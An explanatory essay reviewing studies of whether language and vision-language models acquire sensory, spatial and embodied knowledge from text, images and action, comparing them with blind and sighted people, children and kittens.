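Some facts about appearance are hard to find in text. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, analyzed collections of text and concluded that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Writers have little reason to mention a color that every reader expects. A green banana is more worth mentioning than a yellow one, and some smaller language models answer that bananas are green. Larger models overcome this, probably because their enormous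 training text includes nearly every such fact. GPT-4 correctly answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. In one study, by contrast, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white.

### Remembering or inferring

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colors helped only one object serve its purpose.

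Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 with each group. Sighted people often explained their answers from memory ("The ones we own are colorful"), while blind people tended to reason about purpose, saying, for example, that colors hold a child's attention. GPT-4 mentioned that colorful pictures make stories more engaging, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably picked up from text by sighted people.

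The difference within each pair is a stricter test, because a person gets no credit for merely thinking that books are colorful. On these differences GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.6) but showed no reliable agreement with sighted people (0.23). That would make sense if blind people and GPT-4 had both learned the answers from language, although 30 pairs is a small sample. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why objects are colorful or gets similar answers from its far larger memory. In a letter about the animal study, Kim and colleagues had argued that a system learning from text would also do better if it made inferences, such as concluding that bears have fur from the fact that lions do.

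The problem with the comparison is that Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, but the next study, which used a version from about the same time, describes its model as trained on images.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models and people on a much broader range of words. They used ratings from two existing surveys, which have about 4,442 words in common. In the first, 829 people rated words on scales that include how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is. In the second, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience the thing through each of six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the sense of the body's own state) and through actions with each of five parts of the body (hand or arm,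 foot or leg, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head). Xu and colleagues used seven scales, which they call non-sensorimotor, from the first survey and all 11 from the second.

Xu and colleagues then gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained on text, and the researchers count GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as trained on images too. Each model rated every word four times. On the second survey, the models kept answering that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience a thing instead of how much "you" do.

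The researchers first analyzed each scale separately. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no such shortfall.

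| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second analysis used representational similarity to compare words on all the scales in a group at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. Xu and colleagues treated each word's six sense ratings as a point in six-dimensional space and measured the straight-line distance between every two words. They required at least 50 words, which give 1,225 distances. They calculated these distances for each person and each model, then computed the rank correlation between the human and model distances. They did the same for the seven non-sensorimotor scales and the five movement scales.

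For both companies' models, similarity was highest on the non-sensorimotor scales. For the OpenAI models, it was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was about 0.24 lower on the sensory scales and didn't fall further on the motor scales. The study's summary, that agreement declines from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor, therefore describes the OpenAI models better than the Google ones. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was, so it wasn't a result of comparing abstract words with concrete ones.

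Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may seldom write about the movements they make, since readers already know that drinking from a cup involves a hand. Or concepts of movement may depend more on moving. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would mean that text could never supply what is missing.

### Did images make the difference?

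Xu and colleagues also asked whether training on images had brought some models closer to people. They used the human ratings to calculate how strongly each of the 18 scales correlates with sight. Ease of imagining correlates strongly (0.69) and taste hardly at all (0.01). They then calculated how much better GPT-4 agreed with people than GPT-3.5 did on each scale. GPT-4 had improved most on the scales closest to sight, and a straight line fitted to the data explained about 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. The same analysis comparing Gemini with PaLM 2 explained about 26 percent.

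This is what we would expect if images helped, but the models in each pair differ in much more than images. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, and a newer model trained on more text and more human feedback might improve most on the same scales even without images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of training on images.

Some of their results also suggest that training on images wasn't the only cause of the improvement. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other, by 2.79 standard deviations. For GPT-4, the gap was only 0.05. Photos have no taste, so most of that gain probably came from something else. Gemini had also trained on images, yet its gap on the sight scale was 1.79 standard deviations. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT models reproduce much of how people judge the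 similarity of colors, tones and tastes, and that GPT-4 showed no improvement specific to vision.

### Teaching a model the ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, got a model to agree with people without giving it any new kind of input. They started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to rate words one at a time on the same 11 sense and movement scales. The similarity between its distances and people's was 0.192. On the sight scale, its ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, no better than chance, even though the model accepts images.

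Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a small set of people's ratings, which covered 2,358 words on all 11 scales (25,938 numbers). On 1,572 words it had not trained on, its similarity to people rose to 0.724, and its ratings now correlated with people's above 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales. For "shouter", for example, the original model's ratings were fairly flat across the scales, while the tuned model's peaked at hearing and the mouth, as people's do.

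The improvement also carried over between languages. A version tuned only on English ratings rose in similarity from 0.125 to 0.641 on Dutch words. Another version, tuned only on Dutch ratings of the six senses, improved on English words and even on the movement scales, where its similarity rose from 0.105 to 0.345. It had been given no movement ratings, but words that people rate high on touch often involve the hands.

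Tuning on a different type of task had a much weaker effect. Wu and colleagues tuned a third version on multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, and then asked it for ratings. It was no better than the original model on five of the 11 scales and only slightly better on most of the others. The paper doesn't report whether the version tuned on ratings got better at answering the questions, which would help show whether the ratings had taught it anything about the world or only how to fill in this survey.

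### What a rating measures

A low score on a rating task can mean that the model doesn't know how people experience a thing, or that it doesn't use the scale as people do. The second explanation seems more likely for GPT-4o-mini's score on sight. A model that can describe pictures surely has some information about which things people can see, but a question about a single word gives it nothing to compare the word with. If it rated a flower, a brick and a bus at 5 for sight, each answer would be reasonable, but the ratings wouldn't show how the three differ. Xu and colleagues gave their models lists of 58 words, including the examples that the human raters had used to get a feel for the scale, and GPT-4 agreed with people about sight as well as people agreed with one another. Because the two studies used different models, this comparison can't prove that the format was responsible.

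Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, provide better evidence that much of the information is already in the text. They took word lists like those in the blue-and-cold example from older programs trained only on text, and trained a small network to turn each list into the 11 human ratings. On words the network had not seen, its average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. So even simple word lists contain a good part of what people report about their senses and movements, and the small network only has to learn to extract it.

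The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors for taste and smell and concluded that word patterns capture these senses well. Wu and colleagues' tuned model matched people's rankings worst for taste, with a correlation of 0.56. Both results probably arise because most words have nothing to do with taste, so people rate them close to zero. A program that always guesses a low number makes small errors, but it can't rank words correctly when their ratings hardly differ.

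The gap Xu and colleagues found may not be only a matter of scales. They got broadly similar results when they checked the models against other surveys with different questions, and they judged each model against how much people agreed with one another, which allows for the vagueness of the scales. Their movement results remain the best evidence here that text leaves something out. But because they asked about "human beings", the task became predicting what other people would report. A model could do that well without anything resembling the experience, just as a blind person can say that people see rainbows.

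The comparison with blind people also shows that agreement with an average rater doesn't measure whether someone thinks like a human. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 people blind from an early age and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns on the same six senses. "Haptic compensation" means that touch makes up for some of what sight would supply. Blind people would match sighted raters less closely than other sighted people would, but nobody would conclude that they don't think as humans do. The gap between a model and the average rater is at most a difference in what their concepts contain.

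The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Xu and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, published in June 2026, reports that GPT-4's ratings of how closely people associate colors with concepts correlate strongly with human ratings, but GPT-4 was more than three years old by then. Repeating the surveys with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether the gap on movement has closed. But we would learn less about what words alone can teach, because Fable 5.2, like most leading models, also takes in images.

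## What training on images changes

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, as Xu and colleagues did, can't isolate the effect of training on images. Developers usually make a multimodal model by attaching an image-processing network to a language model they have already trained, so researchers can often make a fairer comparison by testing the language model before and after the addition.

### How a picture gets into a language model

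Most image encoders, the networks that read pictures, start by cutting the picture into square patches and turning each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Jones and colleagues describe one that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and uses patches 32 pixels wide, so seven patches fit along each side and the picture becomes 49 vectors. Several layers of processing then mix information between patches, so the vector for a gray patch can reflect that it is part of an elephant rather than a wall.

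Many encoders come from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or from models trained in the same way. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and it learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Captions such as "a dog on a beach" rarely mention which way the dog is facing, so training does little to make the encoder record it.

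A small connecting network then converts the patch vectors to the length the language model uses for words. The language model might get 49 picture vectors followed by the words of a question, and it predicts the next word as it did before. Developers train the combined system on captions and questions about pictures.

Other models have no such join, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. In Chameleon, a Meta model from 2024, a program replaces each small area of a picture with the closest match from a fixed set of picture codes, which are in the same table as the words. A picture becomes a string of tokens, like a sentence. Meta trained Chameleon on words and pictures together from the start, whereas most multimodal models learn language first.

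### When the words win

A language model has usually read that bananas are yellow before it is trained on any images. If a training question asks for the color of a banana in a photo, the model can usually answer correctly from the words alone, so training does little to strengthen its use of the photo. Xie and Alanwar argue that networks learn to weight each kind of input by how well it predicts the training answers. They cite a study in which researchers blurred the images in 12 sets of visual questions, sometimes until nothing was visible, and found that a large share of three models' answers did not change.

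*VTK-Bench* (2026) distinguishes two ways words can mislead a model. The model may rely on what it learned in training, such as the usual color of bananas. Or it may accept a false statement in the question, such as that a bus is red when the picture shows a blue one.

Xie and Alanwar measured the first of these in six vision-language models. They edited photos so that an object had the wrong color, such as a purple banana, and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The models mostly answered with the color in the picture, at least for a question this simple. On clear photos, they did so 64 to 79 percent of the time, and using the word "banana" instead of "object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. When Xie and Alanwar drained the color from the photos, the word's relative influence grew in five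 of the six models.

Counting is harder. If an edited photo shows a dog with five legs, a model may answer "four" either because its encoder missed the extra leg or because its language network replaced the correct count with the usual one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with pictures in which the true count differs from the familiar one, using probes, which are small separate networks trained to read the count from each layer of the model. It tested two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the models wrongly gave the familiar count, the probes could still read the true count in the middle layers in about half of cases for the smaller model and 62.5 percent for the larger one. The familiar count took over in later layers. Humanity's First Exam had suggested that leading models lose visual detail before they start to reason, but in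 these much smaller models the detail often reached the middle layers.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models from three families. The models completed sentences about pictures less accurately when their expectations from language were stronger, and those expectations could cancel the benefit of using the picture well.

### Thirty models and 1,400 questions

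People who have seen a door swing or a sheet of paper fold can answer questions about these things without looking at them. If training on images gives a model a similar ability, it should also do better on questions without a picture. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 models in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*.

They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Another asks which fruit has the roughest skin. Seven graduate students averaged 86 percent. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent. In four cases Yang and colleagues could compare a vision-language model with the text-only model it came from:

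| Text-only model | Score (%) | Vision-language model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25 | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96 | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32 | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues regard as no clear advantage. All four gains were positive, though, averaging 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on the others, as we would expect if pictures taught the models a little about how things look. But adding pictures also means more training on the text that goes with them, which could explain some of the gain. The size of the gain also depends on which text-only model is used for comparison. It would be about twice as large against the version of Qwen2-7B trained to follow instructions, which scored 47.82.

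The second test used 349 groups of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed if its vector for "small" was closer to "little" than to "big", so guessing would give 50 percent. The best overall score, 72 percent, went to BERT, a text-only model that Google released in 2018. Many mistakes came from spelling or from how common the words are. For example, models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". CLIP was the exception to the general pattern, with the highest score on visual words, 75 percent, but only 65 percent on the rest. CLIP had learned its words from captions, whereas the language models in the table had learned theirs before they were trained on any pictures.

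People scored about as well on the visual questions as on the others (85 and 88 percent), while every model in the main comparison did much worse on them. Models had the most trouble with questions that involved mentally turning or folding a shape. Yang and colleagues blame the training data, since a still photo with a caption doesn't show what happens to a shape when someone turns it. But models can learn some of this from text. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on such questions, its score rose from 58 to 79 percent without any new pictures, although it still reached only about two-thirds at best on the spatial ones. The same training did not significantly help the Qwen2 models. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for comparing the pairs than for judging what current models can do.

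### The eagle and the nail again

Jones and colleagues tested whether training on pictures makes models respond to sentences as people do. They reused the sentences, pictures and sounds from the experiments on embodied simulation. Their main model was ImageBind, a Meta system from 2023 that turns text, pictures and sounds into comparable vectors. They measured, for example, whether the vector for a sentence about an eagle in the sky was closer to a picture of an eagle with its wings out than to one with its wings folded.

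ImageBind's vectors matched for implied shape and color but not for orientation, apparent size or the loudness of sounds. All three CLIP models tested also showed the shape effect. The differences were small, around 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Jones and colleagues then replaced the pictures with plain descriptions, such as "The nail was horizontal", to see where the information got lost. ImageBind could match a picture of a horizontal nail to the word "horizontal", but it did not connect "horizontal" with a sentence about hammering a nail into a wall. In this case the image encoder was adequate, and the failure came from how the model processed the sentence. GPT-2, a text-only model, showed no sensitivity to any of the five properties. They took this as evidence that training on pictures taught ImageBind to pick up what a sentence implies. But the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind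 was not statistically significant, and GPT-2 had never been trained to represent a sentence as a single vector.

ImageBind's scores also predicted some of the variation in people's response times in these experiments. People were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture didn't fit the sentence, and most of that delay remained after the researchers controlled for the model's scores. Another model, ViLT, predicted response times for shape better than CLIP did, although it had learned from only 4 million captioned pictures. ViLT processes words and image patches in a single network from the first layer, so the result may mean that people also combine words and images closely, but the models differ in other ways.

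In 2024, ImageBind's failure on orientation looked like a difference from people. It looks less like one now, because the large test across 18 languages found no convincing orientation effect in people either. No one seems to have repeated the model experiments with current systems, which are far larger and more capable than GPT-2 or ImageBind.

### Removing a direction from Chameleon

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models, rather than at their answers, to see whether a model trained on pictures uses anything it learned from them when it reasons about text.

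Inside a language model, each token has a vector that changes from layer to layer. In Chameleon-7B, they averaged the vectors for all the words in the model's table, did the same for all the picture codes, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction that runs from pictures to words:

v = (average word vector − average picture vector) / length of that difference

Then they gave the model questions in text only. At one early layer, they removed from every token's vector h the part that lies along this direction:

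new h = h − (h · v) v

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then h · v = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and subtracting 3v from h leaves (3.2, −2.4). The new vector has no component along v, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, but it keeps everything at right angles to v. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so the operation removes very little.

The "navigate" test gives directions such as "take five steps, turn around, take five steps" and asks whether you end up where you started. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points, or 69 of 250 questions. On a logic test, which asks for the value of expressions such as "not true and false", accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect, and neither did removing other directions that took away as much of the vectors' total size. Putting some of the removed part back at the next layer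 restored 8 points.

Nine of the 10 model versions that Zhang and colleagues tested showed some effect of this kind with the standard method. The tenth, a larger Chameleon, showed it only when they calculated the direction from real pictures run through the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the operation barely affected the "navigate" test, and the evidence came from a test about colored objects instead. In BAGEL, the operation also cut accuracy on ordinary arithmetic word problems by 53.6 points. The direction also overlapped with tasks that require tracking a long series of changes with no spatial content, so it isn't purely spatial.

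#### Models that never trained on pictures

To test whether training on pictures had created this reliance, Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from text-only models with a similar design. LLaMA-7B, the text-only match for Chameleon, lost only 2 points on "navigate". They conclude that training on pictures introduced the effect in Chameleon. This control is weaker than it seems, because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so a direction in its vectors need not correspond to anything in LLaMA's. LLaMA may have its own direction for spatial reasoning that nobody has looked for.

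The Qwen models are a better test because Alibaba built the vision-language versions from the text-only ones, so their vectors should still largely correspond. The direction mattered in the text-only models too. Removing it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B hurt the spatial test 18.5 points more than the logic test. In the newer text-only Qwen3-8B, the gap was about 34 points, and every task got somewhat worse. In its vision-language version, the gap was 30 points and logic was unharmed. On these figures, training on images mainly separated the direction from other abilities, rather than increasing the model's reliance on it for spatial tasks.

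Text-only models may have such structure because writers describe journeys, rooms and maps, and a model that keeps track of positions predicts those descriptions better. Xie and Alanwar cite studies finding that a model trained on lists of Othello moves represents the state of the board, and that ordinary language models represent places with map-like coordinates. So a network can develop something like a spatial layout without training on images. Zhang and colleagues also note that Alibaba has not fully disclosed the training data for Qwen3, which makes Qwen2.5 the more reliable case.

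The experiment shows that a model relies on the direction, not that training on images made it better at finding its way. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may need to imagine beads to do sums, yet be no better at them than someone who never used one. The experiment also doesn't show that the models form mental pictures, and Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that they do. Chameleon-7B could not do the mental rotation and paper-folding tests, so the evidence from those tests comes from Qwen3-VL models.

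### Learning from text to reason about video

In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in text, pictures, video and sound. They found that more training on text improved the models' reasoning about pictures and sounds more than additional training on pictures and sounds did. This suggests that pictures and sounds are not the best way to learn such reasoning.

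Nine of the models averaged 94.7 percent on questions about single facts, such as what someone in a video said or held. Their average fell to 64.1 percent on questions that required combining two facts. Every model had gotten both facts right separately, so seeing and hearing were not the problem in these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on written scripts that describe videos scene by scene, including speech and other sounds, and come with multiple-choice questions. They trained it first on worked answers, then with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Its average score over nine tests of reasoning about real video and sound rose from 39.80 to 49.39. Training on the videos themselves raised it only to 47.37 and took more than twice as much computing. Scripts that a text-only model made up, without any video, raised it to 47.50.

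The same text training made perception slightly worse. On tests such as identifying which instrument is playing, the average score fell from 77.37 to 76.41, and all seven scores declined. Video training raised the average to 79.07. The best compromise was to train on text first and then on a small amount of video, which gave 48.48 for reasoning and 78.50 for perception.

Each kind of training seems to have improved the skill it gave the model practice in. A script already states that the woman put the keys in the drawer, so a model that reads it practices drawing conclusions but not seeing keys. But Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could already connect sights and sounds to words before this training, so the experiment can't show that a model with no earlier training on video could learn to reason about it from text. The loss of a point in perception is also small, though it would matter to someone who wanted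 the model to watch a security camera.

Geometry problems can separate reading a picture from reasoning more cleanly, because a diagram and a description can contain exactly the same facts. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents 926 problems in both forms, with extra questions that check whether a model can read each fact from the diagram. Training on written reasoning mainly helped models solve the described version. Reinforcement learning with pictures mainly improved their reading of diagrams, especially in models that had already learned to reason well from text. Weakness in either skill didn't explain some errors, because a model could read every fact in a diagram and solve the problem from the description but still fail when it had only the diagram. As the models improved, these errors made up a growing share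 of the remaining errors.

### Weighing two cues

People also combine what they see with other information, and psychologists have a precise account of how they do it well. Suppose you look at a block and feel it at the same time. Your eyes suggest that it is 50 millimeters wide, and your fingers suggest 55. If each sense makes random errors, the most accurate estimate weights each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors (the square of their typical size, σ):

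weight of sight = (1/σ²sight) / (1/σ²sight + 1/σ²touch)

If sight is typically off by 1 millimeter and touch by 2, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25. Sight gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and touch gets 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 millimeters. If a blurred view makes sight typically off by 4 millimeters, its reliability drops to 0.0625 and its weight to 0.2, and the estimate moves to 54. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks reported that people come close to this rule, relying more on touch as the researchers made the view noisier.

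Xie and Alanwar gave the six vision-language models a similar problem. A picture showed a marker on a ruled line, blurred to varying degrees, and a sentence stated the marker's position either exactly or as a range. In some trials the picture and the sentence disagreed slightly. The researchers measured how reliable each model was with each cue alone, used this to calculate how much weight it should give the picture, and compared that with the weight it actually gave. A slope of 1 would mean the weight a model gave the picture changed as much as it should when reliability changed, and a slope of 0 would mean it didn't change at all.

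| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, but none adjusted enough. The exact figures depend on how the stated range is interpreted. The slopes in the table assume that positions outside the range are ruled out and that all positions inside it are equally likely. If the middle of the range is more likely than the edges, the two best models score 0.99.

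The average also doesn't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39 and 78 percent of their answers repeated the middle of the stated range. A model that copies the sentence in 70 percent of trials and reads the picture in the other 30 percent has an average weight of 0.3 on the picture, but it never combines the two as a person does with a block. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the picture hard to read, five of the models ignored the picture almost completely. Copying can be reasonable, though. In 39 percent of the trials with a disagreement, the marker in the picture lay outside the stated range, so at least one cue had to be wrong or unreliable, and people also stop combining two cues when they think the cues have different sources. Xie and Alanwar compared the models with a calculation, not with people doing the same task.

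#### Robots that ignore the instruction

Models that control robots can follow the image instead of the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tested two vision-language-action models in simulation, changing the instruction but not the scene. In one set of tasks, the same scene is used for 10 different goals, so the robot can identify its goal only from the instruction. On those tasks, though, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, followed the new instruction 97 percent of the time.

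In another set, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so during training the model could tell from the scene which object to pick up. When told to pick up a different visible object, OpenVLA-OFT did so in 0 to 1 percent of attempts. It carried out the scene's usual task instead, even when the instruction was gibberish. The second model, π0.5, followed the new instruction 28 percent of the time, carried out the usual task 30 percent of the time and did neither in the other 42 percent. The scene gave the task away to both models, so differences in their training evidently mattered too.

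Xie and Alanwar then tried to produce the effect themselves. They took the tasks in which only the instruction matters and painted a colored square in the corner of every training picture, with one color for each task. The square alone was enough to identify the task, but the model did not learn to use it. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks at test time, the model followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without squares. They think this happened because the original model could already use the instruction, so learning to use the square could not reduce its error any further.

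They compare this to the Stroop effect in people. In the original experiment, people took 63 seconds to name the colors of 100 plain squares and 110 seconds to name the ink colors of 100 words that named other colors, because fluent readers can't help reading the words. Children who can't read yet show little of this interference. In both cases, the skill learned first interferes with the newer one. That may be why a language model that gets pictures late makes so little use of them, and it suggests that the order of training matters as well as its content. Children learn in the opposite order, with about a year of looking before their first words.

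### One child's camera

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tried to reproduce the child's situation more closely in a model published in *Science* in 2024. Their data came from SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), one of the children, known as S, was recorded for about two hours a week from the age of 6 months to 30 months. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of S's recordings, made up to the age of about two, or roughly 1 percent of the child's waking time.

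The model learned much as CLIP did, except that the pictures were frames from the camera and the captions were whatever adults had said to the child at that moment. When the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames, it picked the frame that matched the word about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It could also often recognize new examples of an object against a plain background. So a simple learner can connect some everyday nouns with what they refer to from a tiny fraction of a child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language.

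The model learned from words in the child's surroundings, but it didn't face the child's whole task. The test covered a couple of dozen categories, mostly things a toddler sees often, and the model didn't learn to produce or understand sentences. A transcriber had already divided the speech into words, which a baby has to do alone. The model also benefited from the child's body, because the child had chosen where to turn and what to pick up, and a toddler holding a ball tends to fill the camera's view with it.

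Even so, the recordings are much messier than captioned photos. *Objects Before Words* (2026) points out that adults speak only now and then, and often about things out of view. When someone mentions the ball, the frame may show no ball, or a ball among a dozen other toys. The paper uses software to pick out objects and follow them for a few seconds around each remark, then match the remark to the whole group of objects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the 2024 model on a harder test with 15 choices.

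Other follow-up work has addressed two objections to the original. The first was that a training program normally goes over the same recordings many times in random order, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trained its model on the recordings once, in chronological order, and it still learned to connect words with objects. The second was that one child's recordings might be unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake's *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used software to transcribe more of the speech, which gave seven times as much data and made it possible to train models on each of the three children's recordings. The approach worked for all three.

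Verbs are harder to learn from images than nouns, because a single image rarely shows what "open" means. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) trained models on pictures of a scene before and after an action, with a description of the action. Models that also had to predict the second picture learned words better, if they had enough text to learn from too. The benefit was mostly for verbs that name an outcome, such as "break", which a before-and-after pair of pictures shows, and not for verbs that name a manner of moving, such as "wiggle".

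### Pictures on a budget of 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge tests whether pictures help a model learn language itself when it has only as much text as a person might get. Competitors train models on at most 100 million words. Until 2025 the contest had a separate track for models that also used pictures. *Looking to Learn* (2025), one of the entries, describes that track's data as about 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words that go with pictures, made up of web captions and descriptions people spoke while using a mouse to trace what they were describing.

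The organizers test grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Training on pictures has not improved scores on this test. In 2024, no entry in the picture track beat the organizers' baseline models. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) beat earlier baselines, but its picture-trained models were still worse at grammar than its text-only ones. Averaging the weights of the two kinds of model recovered part of the lost accuracy.

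The decline in grammar may come from the captions rather than the pictures. Half the words a model in this track trains on come from captions, and a caption such as "man on a bench in the park" has no verb, so it gives no example of subject-verb agreement. To find out, someone would have to train a model on the same captions without the pictures and check whether its grammar declines as much.

Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas reported in 2023 that pictures helped models trained on little text learn word meanings, but that most of the benefit disappeared when the models had plenty of text. This would help explain why Yang and colleagues found gains of only 2 or 3 points in models that had already been trained on billions of words. It also fits the idea that a child, who gets far less language, depends more on seeing what people are talking about.

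The 2025 contest, summarized in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), was the last with a separate picture track. Under the 2026 rules, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), competitors in the main tracks may use captioned pictures, so models that use pictures now compete directly with models that don't.

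## What a body that acts adds

The model that learned nouns from one child's head camera was helped by the child's choices about where to turn and what to pick up. Many people who say that intelligence needs a body care less about arms or legs than about being able to make such choices, because they think a learner gets something from acting that it can't get from watching.

### Causing, predicting and correcting

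A learner that acts causes a change, predicts what it will sense as a result, and learns from the difference between the prediction and what happens. What it improves this way is its world model. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define a world model by two parts: the state of the environment, including facts the learner can't observe directly, and a transition model that gives the next state from the current state and the action:

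next state = T(current state, action)

Suppose a robot is tapping a cup along a table that ends at the 40-centimeter mark. The cup stands at 20. Each unit of tapping strength moves a full cup 1 centimeter and an empty cup 2, but the cup is opaque, so the robot can't see which it is. The state is the cup's position plus this hidden fact, and the transition is:

next position = position + slide × strength

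The robot treats both cases as equally likely, so it expects a slide of 1.5 per unit of strength. It taps with strength 4 and predicts that the cup will end up at 26, but the cup stops at 24. An empty cup would have reached 28, so this one is full. The robot can now calculate that moving the cup to 34 takes a tap of strength 10. The same tap would have sent an empty cup to 44 and off the table.

Someone who only saw a video of the cup sliding 4 centimeters couldn't tell a strong tap on a full cup from a gentle tap on an empty one. The robot could, because it knew how hard it had tapped. It could also choose a tap that would show whether the cup was full. A watcher can learn from a recording that includes the strength of every tap, but still depends on whoever made it to have tried informative taps.

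### The kittens on the carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment in which pairs of kittens saw nearly the same things, but only one kitten in each pair controlled what they saw. They raised ten pairs mostly in the dark and put each pair in a small lit carousel for three hours a day, for up to eight weeks. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements pulled a basket carrying the other kitten on the opposite side of the carousel.

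Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. The ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. After two days of running around freely in a lit room, the kittens that had ridden behaved normally, so the carousel had only delayed the skill.

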